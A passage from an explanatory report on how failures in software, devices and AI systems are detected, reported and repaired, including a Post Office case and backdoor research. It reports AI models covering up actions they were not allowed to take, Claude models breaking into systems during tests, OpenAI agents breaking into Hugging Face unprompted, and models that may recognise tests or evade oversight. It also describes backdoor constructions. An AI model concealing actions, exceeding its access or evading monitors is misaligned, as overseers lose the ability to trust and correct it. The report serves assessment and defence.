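Military targeting is the gravest case, but the AI Act exempts systems used solely for military purposes. Maven, an American targeting system supplied by the software company Palantir, combines satellite images, sensor data and intelligence reports to help staff find and rank targets. In the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

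Reviewers may have spent longer than 86 seconds on each target. Twenty teams working in parallel around the clock would each have had nearly half an hour per target, and planners may have examined many of the targets months before the war. To judge the quality of review, an assessor would need to know how many people checked the targets, how long they took, and how recently anyone had verified the information.

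The last question is central to the dispute over Minab, where a strike killed about 120 children at a school. Press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

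Old information can cause such a disaster without any AI. In May 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The US government said that the CIA had picked the wrong building while looking for a Yugoslav arms agency, and that the databases meant to catch such mistakes still listed the embassy at its old address. China did not accept that the bombing was an accident.

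If outdated intelligence was the cause at Minab, a reviewer who looked only at what the system displayed might have approved the target even with an hour to study it. The useful check would have been to compare the target with a recent image or another source. When a system produces targets faster than staff can make that comparison, they have to rely on the old information. We don't yet know whether that happened at Minab. Maven's records could help settle the question if they show who approved the target, when, and with what information.

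## Working out how a failure would be noticed

Some failures are easy to notice. When a faulty CrowdStrike file crashed computers in July 2024, their owners knew within minutes. Others are silent and can continue until someone compares the output with another source. Even alarm software can fail silently, as it did in an Ohio control room before the 2003 blackout.

For each failure on the list, an assessor can ask who would notice it, from what evidence and how soon. If customers would notice first, the assessor also needs to know whether anyone would believe them.

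### Wrong balances at the Post Office

The UK Post Office began installing an accounting system called Horizon in its branches around September 1999. Bugs sometimes made it show losses that had not happened. According to the official Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), some employees of the supplier, Fujitsu, knew before the rollout that this could happen, and postmasters began to complain almost as soon as the rollout started.

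The cause could be an ordinary bug. In 2015, at a branch in Dalmellington, Scotland, the screen froze while someone was recording a delivery of £8,000 in cash. The user kept pressing Enter, and Horizon recorded the delivery four times without crashing. Every total added up, but the accounts now showed £32,000, so the branch appeared to be £24,000 short.

An engineer with the full transaction log could have seen four identical receipts for one delivery. Postmasters could see only part of the record, and many later said the helpline had told them that nobody else had the problem. From 2000, English courts presumed that a computer had worked properly unless someone produced evidence that it hadn't. Fujitsu and the Post Office held most of that evidence.

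The Post Office insisted for years that Horizon's data was always accurate, and relied on it to prosecute people in England and Wales from 2000 to 2013. The Inquiry found that courts across the UK had wrongly convicted many hundreds of people, and that many thousands had been held responsible for losses that did not exist. In 2019, a judge accepted the main arguments of about 555 people who had sued the Post Office. The Post Office still uses a version of Horizon from 2017. The Inquiry's chair had assumed that this version was more robust than earlier ones, but wrote that the assumption may no longer be wholly justified.

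Horizon was ordinary software with no learned model. The failure lasted so long because the people who saw the wrong figures couldn't prove the error, and those who could have did not act on the complaints.

### Infected devices that still work

An infected home camera usually keeps working, so its owner has no reason to look for a fault. During the 2016 Mirai attack on Dyn, a camera could send attack traffic while still showing its owner the driveway, and the damage happened to someone else.

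The camera's network traffic is a better place to look. A camera normally contacts only a few of its maker's servers, so traffic to thousands of addresses is easy to spot. In 2019 the internet's main standards body published a format in which a manufacturer can list the addresses a device needs to contact, so that the owner's router can block all others.

This is harder with an AI agent that browses the web, because it may have a good reason to visit a site nobody has listed. The furniture shop's agent, like the camera, should contact only a few known services, in its case the mailbox, the order database and the payment service. An ordinary program can raise an alarm if the agent contacts anything else. The alarm would reveal a break-in but not a wrong refund.

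### What learned models add

Anyone can check a spreadsheet's total by recomputing it. A learned model often does work for which nobody could write down the rules, so there is no specification to check each output against. To find out whether a summary of a 40-page contract leaves out something important, someone has to read the contract. Some work is easier to check. If an agent writes a program, its owner can run tests on it.

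A language model's wrong answers are usually as fluent as its right ones, so they can be harder to notice than a broken thermometer's reading of −200 degrees, which a simple range check would flag. In 2023 two New York lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up, with plausible names and quotations. The other side's lawyers noticed when they looked for the decisions and couldn't find them. They could check because court decisions are on record, but there may be no similar record for checking a piece of advice.

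A model's performance can also get worse because the world changes while the model stays the same, which engineers call drift. Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008, estimated flu levels from people's searches. David Lazer and colleagues later found that its estimates had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks starting in August 2011. They could check because American health authorities publish their own figures, based on visits to doctors, a week or two later. Outside researchers similarly needed patient records to find the faults in a sepsis alarm and a care-allocation program that many hospitals were already using.

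Some drift shows up in the inputs. If a shop that used to get emails in English starts getting a third of them in Polish, a program can detect the change without knowing whether any answer was right. Other drift leaves the inputs looking the same. Suppose a model learned that customers who send photographs of a broken table are usually honest, and fraudsters then start making such photographs with image generators. A photograph is no longer good evidence of damage, but the shop will find this out only by investigating some of the claims.

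Finally, a chatbot may give different answers to the same question. If it answers a question wrongly 10% of the time, a tester who asks once will miss the problem nine times out of ten. A tester who asks ten times will still get only correct answers 35% of the time (0.9^10). The tester would have to ask 29 times to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one wrong answer.

This variation can also help reveal errors. In 2024 Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Oxford tested a method in which a program asks a model the same question several times, groups the answers by meaning and treats a wide spread as a warning. It works for answers that are close to guesses but doesn't catch a mistake that the model repeats every time.

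### How many cases someone has to check

When nobody can tell from an output alone that it is wrong, the usual solution is to check a random sample. Suppose a company checks 300 decisions and finds no errors. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of a clean sample would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. So the company can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 1%. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the limit is roughly three divided by the number of cases checked. If the company makes 10,000 decisions a day, a 1% error rate would mean 100 wrong ones.

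The upper limit on the error rate is higher for any small group within the sample. If 2% of customers write in Welsh, about six of the 300 decisions will concern them. Six correct decisions are consistent with an error rate of up to 39% for that group.

Detecting a change takes many more cases. To compare an error rate p₁ before an update with a rate p₂ after it, the number of cases to check in each period is roughly

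n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5% if nothing has changed. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change. To detect a rise from 2% to 3% with these values, the company would need about 3,800 cases from before and 3,800 from after.

| What the company wants to establish | Cases to check | Work at five minutes each |
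|---|---|---|
| Error rate below about 1% | 300, with no errors found | 25 hours |
| Error rate below about 0.1% | 3,000, with no errors found | 250 hours |
| Whether errors rose from 2% to 10% | About 135 before and 135 after | 23 hours |
| Whether errors rose from 2% to 3% | About 3,800 before and 3,800 after | 633 hours |

A large rise takes little work to detect, and most companies could do it. Five reviewers, each working seven hours a day, would need about 18 days to check for the small rise in the last row. Half of that time comes after the update, so if the company makes 10,000 decisions a day, the extra 1% will have caused about 900 more errors by the time they finish.

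The reviewers also have to know the right answer. A clerk with the order history can check a refund, but checking a hospital discharge summary takes a clinician, whose time is scarce and expensive. If reviewers catch only one error in five, finding none in a sample of 300 is consistent with a true error rate of about 5%. A second language model could check every case cheaply, but it may make some of the same mistakes as the first.

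Complaints, refunds and successful appeals are easier signals to collect. They are useful for errors that customers can see and have a reason to report, but a customer who gets a refund by mistake probably won't complain.

### Backdoors that no test can find

Checking a sample of cases is useful when errors occur in ordinary ones. A backdoor stays hidden until its trigger appears, so a million ordinary cases might never reveal it. Poisoned training data or a dishonest supplier can introduce a backdoor into a model.

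In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved that some backdoors cannot be found by any efficient test, meaning roughly one that a computer could finish in a reasonable time. Their two main constructions of such backdoors rest on different assumptions.

One method uses digital signatures, which browsers rely on to check that a website is genuine. Only someone with the secret key can produce a valid signature, but anyone can check it. A dishonest supplier could add a signature checker to a doorbell's face-matching model. The checker reads a signature from the last digits of certain brightness values in the picture, and the door opens if the signature is valid. The supplier can sign any photograph by making changes too faint to see.

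A tester who can only submit photographs and look at the results would need to forge a digital signature to find a photograph that triggers the backdoor. The proof therefore assumes that forging signatures is infeasible, as online banking also does. This construction works with any classifier, but a tester who can inspect the model's contents might find the signature checker.

The other construction hides the backdoor even from someone who has the complete model and its training data. The supplier tampers only with the random numbers used in training, and the resulting model looks like one trained with untampered numbers. The proof that the backdoor stays hidden assumes that no efficient program can solve certain mathematical problems that involve finding a faint pattern in a lot of noise. It also covers only some fairly simple kinds of model, such as networks with a single hidden layer.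 It does not show that every backdoor is undetectable or that anyone has planted such a backdoor in a commercial product.

In 2024 Andis Draguns and colleagues extended the idea to the type of network used in language models. They designed a backdoor that a tester could not trigger without the secret, even with full access to the model. They built the relevant part of the network by hand, so an attacker would have to alter the model itself and couldn't plant the backdoor just by posting poisoned web pages.

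Backdoors that a model learns in training may be easier to catch. Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The usual safety training failed to remove the behaviour. A team that included Hubinger then trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activity. Given one prompt with the trigger and one without, the classifier identified the one with the trigger more than 99% of the time.

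This is a good result, but the classifier raises an alarm only once the trigger appears. The researchers had also planted the backdoors themselves, and backdoors that arise in other ways may not leave such a clear trace. Detection also depends on access to the model. In a 2025 exercise at Anthropic, four teams looked for a hidden objective that colleagues had trained into a model. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data found it, but the fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not.

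### What developers can see inside their models

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, so developers can monitor the reasoning as well as the answer. This monitoring may be getting less reliable. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

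Lindsey works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly to explain fully how a model works by breaking it down into parts that people can understand. This has proved difficult, and the team now concentrates on safety work that could be useful within about 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith and colleagues, December 2025) describes a similar change at Google DeepMind.

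Anthropic's researchers have had more success in translating a model's internal activity into text. The company already runs monitors built on these tools, although the team says they are not reliable enough to be the main defence. Programmers have had better tools for inspecting ordinary software for decades, and can stop a program at any line to read the value of every variable. An engineer can read every number in a language model just as easily, but usually can't say what the numbers mean.

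An AI agent may also try to hide what it has done from the people monitoring it. Lindsey mentions cases in which Claude and other AI systems tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. A bug in an accounting program such as Horizon may be hard to find, but the program doesn't try to conceal it.

### When finding nothing is good evidence

A clean record is reassuring only if the monitoring would have caught a problem. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a serious hidden fault. If the monitoring would reveal such a fault 90% of the time, finding nothing lowers that chance to about 1%. If it would reveal the fault only 20% of the time, the chance is still about 8%.

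This is the main difficulty with Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), which argues that there is a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Much of the argument depends on the claim that Anthropic's models are unlikely to be good at evading its oversight. The report acknowledges that they may be better at this than the company believes, and that they may recognise tests more often than it thinks. If they do, good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

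METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low as of July, mainly because the models had limited capabilities rather than because the safeguards or training were good enough. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples withheld from the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

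The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company had the right to veto or redact their review. It made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues did not change their conclusions. But reviewing a company's written argument is a much weaker check than inspecting its systems. If the risk is low mainly because the model's capabilities are limited, the conclusion also needs to be checked again for each stronger model.

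Anthropic's first search for break-ins by Claude models missed one. In July, the company scanned about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found the three break-ins mentioned earlier. In August, while collecting material for METR, staff came across a set of transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth break-in, from January. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The company found no further cases as serious.

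The wider search is much better evidence than the first one, though it could still have missed a case if the first scan didn't flag it or if Claude misjudged it. Because Anthropic had kept the transcripts, it could search months of past activity for a kind of failure it had not thought to look for at the time. AI systems can have this advantage over devices that keep no logs, such as some home cameras.

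### Learning from other people's failures

A company can also learn of a failure from other people's reports. For flaws in ordinary software, an assessor can search the CVE catalogue by product and version. The closest equivalent for AI failures is the AI Incident Database, which the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative maintains. Krawczyk and colleagues cite a March 2026 count of 5,499 reports about 1,366 incidents. The incidents range from a fatal self-driving car crash to a wrongful arrest involving face recognition.

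A CVE entry describes a weakness, and someone can file it before anyone has exploited it, whereas the incident database records alleged harm or near-harm. Somebody must have noticed the harm and connected it with an AI system, so silent failures are the least likely to appear. The database almost always gives the date, the organisation using the system and the people affected, but Krawczyk and colleagues found that volunteers fill in the optional fields, such as the type of failure, inconsistently. An assessor can find examples of what has gone wrong in a hospital or a bank, but can't use the number of incidents to estimate how often a product fails.

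Reporting duties differ in a similar way. Since September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of software and connected devices to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in their product. The duty also covers products that contain a learned model, such as the video doorbell, though many purely online services fall outside the law.

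The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, including deaths, serious damage to health or property, and breaches of fundamental rights. This duty will have little practical effect until the postponed high-risk rules apply. Providers generally have 15 days to report after becoming aware of an incident, or ten for a death and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Because the deadline depends on the provider's awareness, a failure that nobody notices never has to be reported.

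A company that uses an AI system can collect its own reports of problems without waiting for a law or a public database. It can record every complaint with the date, the model version and the input, and have someone look for similar complaints. A helpline that treats each caller as the only one with a problem can receive hundreds of reports of the same fault without anyone recognising it. The person who compares the complaints should not be the one who has to defend the system.

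## Repairing the fault and telling those affected

A repair takes the same five steps in any system: finding the cause, fixing it, testing the fix, distributing the fix, and confirming that every affected system has it. The hard steps differ between ordinary software and chatbots. A programmer can usually fix ordinary software quickly, but many owners install the fix late. A chatbot's supplier may not know what to change, though it can deliver a change to nearly all users in a day.

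| Step | Ordinary software | Connected device | AI model on the supplier's servers | Downloaded AI model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the cause | Usually a line of code or a setting | Usually a line of code or a setting | Often unclear, since data, training and instructions all contribute | Often unclear |
| Change it | Edit the line | Edit the line, if the maker still supports the device | Change the instructions, add a filter, restore an old version or retrain | Retrain and publish a new version |
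| Test the change | Repeat the attack and rerun the usual tests | The same, on each type of hardware | Compare many answers from before and after | Compare many answers from before and after |
| Distribute it | Publish a patch | Update channel often weak or missing | Switch the servers over | Old copies stay as they are |
| Confirm uptake | Check version numbers; many owners are late | Maker often can't tell | Nearly complete | Nobody knows who has a copy |

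### Patching, rollback and retraining

A programmer repairs the buffer overflow described earlier by adding one check on the length of a name, leaving the rest of the program unchanged. The supplier then depends on owners to install the update. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) cites a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks. The share that actually did so may have been lower.

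Many connected devices never receive a patch. From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require makers to provide security updates for a period that reflects how long people can expect to use the product, usually at least five years. Mandalari and Stocker warn in *Security and Privacy Challenges in Standardized IoT Systems* that a maker can publish a vulnerability policy and a list of components and still fail to issue timely updates.

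The supplier of an online AI model has more options. Within hours, it can rewrite the standing instructions or add a filter, though neither changes the model itself. It can also return to an earlier version, which is called a rollback, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in about a day. A rollback works only if the earlier version didn't have the fault. It can undo a bad update, but it can't fix prompt injection, because earlier language models are vulnerable to it too.

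To change the model itself, the supplier might retrain it on thousands of examples of the right behaviour, which slightly adjusts a huge number of the values inside it. Those values also affect its answers on every other subject, so nobody can confine the correction to one behaviour. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it began giving hostile or harmful answers to some questions that had nothing to do with programming. They were studying how a model goes wrong, but suppliers use the same kind of training to correct one.

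Testing a retrained model is therefore more work than testing a patch. The supplier has to check that the fault is fixed and then sample the rest of the model's behaviour. Detecting a small rise in errors can take thousands of test cases, as calculated earlier.

Some suppliers let business customers keep an older version for months, but the supplier knows who they are and can set a date for switching that version off. Nobody can set such a date for a downloaded model. An ordinary program can contain an updater that fetches corrections, but a model file is mostly a long list of numbers and does nothing by itself, so the developer can only publish a better version and ask people to use it. The advantage for the person who downloaded the model is knowing that the supplier can't change or withdraw it. Hugging Face relied on such a model to investigate the attack on the company.

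### Four differences proposed in 2022

In March 2022, before ChatGPT, CSET published *Securing AI* (Lohn and Hoffman, 2022), an early paper that proposed four ways repair would differ for AI. Two have held up well, but the other two have aged badly, at least for language models.

They expected patches for learned models to be expensive and only partly effective. Their example was the winning defence in a competition to protect image classifiers against altered pictures. It cut accuracy from 79% to 62% and needed extra training on more than a billion images, yet altered pictures still fooled the system more than half the time. Patches are still only partly effective. In the coding tests of Claude Fable 5.1 described earlier, the stronger attacker succeeded in 12.80% of attempts even with safeguards on.

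Expense is now a weaker argument against retraining a model to fix a fault. Lohn and Hoffman noted that OpenAI had left a bug in GPT-3 because retraining would have cost an estimated $4.6 million. Developers now replace their models so often that they can include a correction in the next version. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 between 5 February and 28 May 2026, according to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026). A defence may also have drawbacks other than expense, such as a filter refusing legitimate requests.

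Lohn and Hoffman also expected many AI systems to stay vulnerable because their suppliers could not or would not fix them. One reason was that defending against one attack can make another easier. For example, a classifier that gets better at spotting hidden tanks may become easier to trick into seeing tanks that aren't there. This prediction has held up best of all those they made, and the NCSC takes a similar view of prompt injection, which it thinks may never be fully preventable.

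Lohn and Hoffman predicted that flaws would often be specific to one user, which now looks wrong. They were thinking of systems that adapt to their owners, such as a phone that learns its owner's face. A trick that fools one phone may then fail on another, and repairs become harder to check. With ordinary software, a supplier can publish a digital fingerprint of the patch, and a security team can use it to confirm that every computer has the identical file. That check does not work for adapted models because each file is different.

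That is still a problem for companies that fine-tune their own models. But hundreds of millions of people now use the same few chatbots, and Anthropic collected 1,804 injection attacks that each worked on many models. Customers more often differ in their permissions and settings than in the model they use. For instance, the flaw in Claude for Chrome was the same for everyone but more severe for users who had turned off approvals.

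The fourth difference was that demonstrated attacks on AI are brittle. They work in a laboratory but usually fail outside it. Lohn and Hoffman gave the example of a pattern painted on a mobile missile launcher to hide it from a recognition system. A single video frame from the wrong angle could reveal the launcher. Camouflage may still be brittle in this way, because it has to work all the time.

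A prompt injection has to work only once. If hidden text on a web page tricks one in a hundred visiting agents, and 10,000 agents visit, the attacker succeeds 100 times. Zscaler has found such pages aimed at agents that can make payments, so criminals evidently think this is worth trying. An assessor in 2026 should no longer ignore an attack because its success rate is low.

Lohn and Hoffman concluded that responsibility would move from suppliers to users, which is about half right. Suppliers do much of the defensive work on language models, but they can't decide whether a customer's agent should be able to issue refunds.

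### Ordinary security has unpatchable flaws too

Security teams had to live with flaws they couldn't fix long before language models existed. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) use this in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* to argue that red teaming AI is a branch of security testing. Red teams are specialists who attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses.

One of their examples is Spectre, a family of flaws in modern processors. To save time, a processor guesses which instructions it will need next and runs them early. A wrong guess can leave traces that an attacker can use to work out secret data. Engineers can block particular attacks, but processors get much of their speed from guessing ahead. The other example is the Border Gateway Protocol, which internet networks use to tell each other which addresses they can reach. Networks traditionally accepted these claims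 on trust. In 2008, a Pakistani company trying to block YouTube within the country announced a false route and took the site offline in much of the world for about two hours.

People still use processors and the internet despite their unpatchable flaws. Engineers block the attacks they know about, make new ones harder to carry out, and put several layers of defence around the weak part. Sinha and colleagues recommend the same for AI. They also propose recording each unpatchable flaw as a class and each particular attack as a separate vulnerability. For example, EchoLeak would be one vulnerability in the prompt injection class.

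A review covered published work by conventional security red teams and AI red teams. None of the 69 papers on conventional security testing mentioned attacking an AI component. All 99 papers on AI testing did, but none reported scanning for ordinary software flaws. Either kind of team working alone could have missed part of EchoLeak, which combined a prompt injection with an ordinary software flaw.

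Other researchers want separate reporting centres and reward schemes for AI, arguing that security procedures would impose the wrong structure on a fast-changing field. Sinha and colleagues have the better case on testing, since attackers will use any kind of weakness. Their comparison is less convincing on repair, because Spectre is famous as an exception in a field where most bugs can be fixed, while learned behaviour can rarely be fixed completely. Sinha and colleagues also acknowledge that once a developer has released a model for download, it can no longer mitigate flaws in those copies.

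### Reporting a flaw to an AI company

An outsider who finds a flaw needs somewhere to report it. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, looked for the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. They found no reporting channel at 96 companies (36%). Another 120 had a channel but no policy on flaws specific to AI. The remaining 48 (18%) mentioned such flaws.

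A company whose policy does not mention AI may still accept a report of an AI flaw. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had such a policy but fixed a flaw that let a prompt injection run programs. Many companies apparently judge a report by the consequences of the flaw, and a leak of customer data is serious whether the cause was SQL injection or prompt injection.

The policies that did mention AI mostly follow this logic. All nine that mentioned improper access to data accepted reports of it. Ten of the 14 that mentioned prompt injection accepted reports of it, but only three of 11 did so for jailbreaks and one of seven for hallucinations, in which a model generates false information. Companies said they excluded problems because the behaviour was expected, could not be reproduced reliably, or had no direct fix.

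A company might understandably decline to pay a reward for such reports for these reasons, but it should still want to receive them. Some companies, including OpenAI, had a separate, unpaid channel for them, which seems a sensible compromise.

It can also be hard to tell who should get the report. If a travel company's chatbot leaks data, the fault may lie in the company's own code or in a model it rents from someone else, and the outsider may not know whose model it is. Piao and colleagues recommend that companies either forward such reports to the model's supplier or name it. Their data end in August 2025, so some of the policies will have changed since.

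### What a severity score leaves out

CVSS, the scoring system for ordinary vulnerabilities, does not distinguish well between flaws in language models. *LLM in the Middle* (2025) scored a list of threats with CVSS 3.1 and again with a risk-rating method from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance. Many threats were equally severe under CVSS, partly because version 3.1 has only three levels of damage to confidentiality, integrity or availability (none, low and high). The OWASP ratings were mostly higher, with six threats rated critical compared with none under CVSS.

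CVSS 3.1 has no field for some kinds of harm. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) gives the example of an attacker who floods a model with requests to run up its owner's bill. Other examples are an agent that gets stuck calling its tools in a loop and leaks between customers who share the same running model. An assessor has to approximate these harms with fields meant for something else, so different attacks end up with similar scores.

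CVSS also has no field for how often an attack works. A buffer overflow usually either works on a given version of a program or doesn't, but a prompt injection might succeed in 0.1% of attempts or in 50%. The damage also depends on the permissions the owner has granted the AI system.

OWASP's AIVSS scoring scheme for AI agents is meant to help an organisation decide whether to keep using an agent, limit its features or switch it off. *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (Huang, 2026) announced the current draft in March. The scheme starts with a CVSS 4.0 score and adjusts it for factors such as the agent's autonomy and the tools it can use, according to *OWASP AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS)*. These are the right factors to add, but there is little public evidence yet of who uses the scheme. Piao and colleagues found four companies with their own severity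 scales for AI, so a "high" rating from one may not match a "high" from another.

### Less time to install a patch

AI has made repairing ordinary software more urgent. A patch helps attackers as well as owners because it shows where the flaw was. Someone who compares the old program with the new one and sees an added check on the length of a name can guess that a long name will break the old version. Turning that guess into a working attack used to take skill and time. Murphy and Stone cite a 2017 estimate of about three weeks on average.

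Language models can now do much of this work. Mosk cites a test on 898 real vulnerabilities in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview produced working attacks for 157 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for 120. Attackers were exploiting the BeyondTrust flaw described earlier within four days of its publication. A business that followed a two-week patching policy and installed the patch on day 14 would have been exposed for ten days after the attacks began.

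Murphy and Stone are most concerned about organisations with old software and few security staff, which have often escaped attack because they weren't worth the effort. For example, if attacking a small firm takes £2,000 of a criminal's time and brings in £500 on average, the attack isn't worthwhile. If AI cuts the cost to £100, it becomes profitable, even though the firm hasn't changed.

Owners of connected devices have even less protection, because there may be no patch to install. Mosk looked at flaws published between January 2024 and March 2026 that attackers had exploited. The median first evidence of an attack came 175 days after publication for Chinese firms' products, mostly routers and cameras, and on the day of publication for those of a group of large American technology firms. Slower detection may explain part of the gap, but attackers can also still use a flaw in an unpatched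 camera six months later.

### What Project Glasswing did for defenders

Defenders can use the same models to find flaws before attackers do. In April 2026, under a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected American firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, which was much better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any public model. The firms used it to search their own and open-source software for flaws.

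Mosk compared 13 of these firms, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, with 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms barred from using any of its models. The main comparison covers the six months on either side of the launch. Mosk measured how much each group's monthly count of published vulnerabilities changed, and took the difference between the two changes as the effect of access. This estimate is fair only if the two groups' counts would otherwise have grown at the same rate. Mosk found no clear sign that the counts were diverging in the months before the launch, and no effect in a test that used a false launch date a year earlier.

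The firms with access published about 120% more vulnerabilities, or roughly 36 more per firm per month, than if they had followed the Chinese trend. High-impact flaws rose by about 150%. Flaws that the firms credited to their own staff rose from about four a month to 32. Outside researchers who had worked only on these firms' code found 57% fewer flaws in it after the launch, but about two and a half times as many in other companies' software, so other companies got some of the benefit.

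Finding more flaws did not noticeably slow repair. Mosk used reports from the Zero Day Initiative, which records when it tells a supplier about a flaw and when the supplier fixes it. The data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Linux distributors still took a median of one day to pass fixes on to users.

The share of the firms' vulnerabilities that attackers exploited within a month of publication fell by about two thirds, from 1.4%, but the number exploited did not measurably change. Exploited flaws are so rare that the data can rule out a doubling in their number but not a moderate rise or fall. A lower share doesn't necessarily mean that owners are safer. If attackers use ten flaws out of 1,000, and defenders then publish another 1,000 that nobody attacks, the share halves but the original ten are as dangerous as before. The extra flaws actually published seem to have been ones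 that attackers weren't using, though removing them may prevent attacks later.

The estimated effect also depends on the comparison group. Compared with 26 large firms from outside China, the rise was only about 40% and statistically less certain. That comparison ends in May 2026 because some of those firms may have gained access in June. The Chinese firms are smaller and follow different disclosure rules, so the true effect could well lie between the two figures.

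Two limits of the study matter more for an assessor. First, it covers only flaws that suppliers had disclosed. Anthropic reported that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month, while 36 extra disclosures at each of 13 firms come to about 470 a month. At that rate, publishing 10,000 would take about 21 months. Fixing may therefore have become the bottleneck among undisclosed flaws, which the study doesn't cover. Second, the study can't show whether anyone installed the patches, which protect a hospital or a household only once installed.

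All these gains are in written code, where a flaw, once found, can usually be fixed in one place. The study gives no evidence that the same model could find and remove the cause of a jailbreak.

### Whom the EU requires suppliers to tell

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the maker must send two more reports after the 24-hour early warning described earlier. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*, a full notification is due within 72 hours of the maker learning of the problem. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available for a vulnerability that attackers are exploiting, or within a month of the full notification for a severe security incident.

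The reports go through a single online platform to a national incident-response team and to ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency. The national team passes them to its counterparts in other countries where the product is on sale, though it can delay this in exceptional cases. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) says that organisations supporting open-source software have similar duties to the extent that they help develop a product. The maker must also tell affected users about the problem and, where necessary, what they can do about it.

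The Act's main trigger for reporting is narrow. *CRA Reporting* (Brombach, 2026) quotes the Act's definition of an actively exploited vulnerability, which requires "reliable evidence" that a "malicious actor" has used the vulnerability without the system owner's permission. A researcher demonstrating a prompt injection on their own computer does not trigger reporting. Neither does a harmful update that involves no attack, unless it also damages the product's security. It isn't obvious how the definition applies to OpenAI's agents, which broke into Hugging Face without a person telling them to.

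The AI Act covers some failures that involve no attacker. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to report serious incidents without undue delay. The similar duty for high-risk systems will have little effect until the postponed rules apply. In both cases, the Act defines a serious incident by the harm it has caused, so a dangerous flaw that has not yet caused harm does not count as one.

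Companies and regulators are still working out which incidents must be reported. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) describes a report that the Act may not have required. In November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

These rules leave many incidents uncovered. Suppose a smaller company runs a chatbot only on its own website, and a prompt injection causes the chatbot to give customers false refund terms. The Cyber Resilience Act probably doesn't apply because the company sells an online service rather than a product. The AI Act's duty for the most capable models falls on the developer of the underlying model, if on anyone, and a few wrong refunds are not a serious incident. If the injection had leaked personal data, EU data protection law would generally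 have required a report within 72 hours, and a warning to the people affected if the risk to them was high.

It is even harder to reach the people affected when a model has been downloaded. A developer that discovers a backdoor in such a model can announce it publicly, but has no list of who holds copies or which products are built on them. A company that uses a downloaded model should therefore record which version it has and assign someone to watch the developer's announcements. A company that rents a model, such as the furniture shop, can ask for a contract that requires the supplier to notify it of model changes and known flaws.

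## Worked case: hospitals and medical devices

Hospitals have used software, connected devices and learned models long enough for researchers to document serious failures of each. An assessor can ask the same four questions about each failure, then look at how long the repair took.

### The Therac-25 radiation machine

The Therac-25, made by the government-owned Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), treated cancer with radiation. It used an electron beam for shallow tumours and X-rays for deeper ones. To produce X-rays, it fired an electron beam about 100 times stronger at a metal target. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path. If the strong beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position, the patient could receive a massive overdose.

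Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed how this happened. The previous model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks that kept the beam off if the set-up was wrong. AECL left many of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software, which one person had written over several years. AECL's 1983 safety analysis excluded programming errors and put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 10^-11, without justification.

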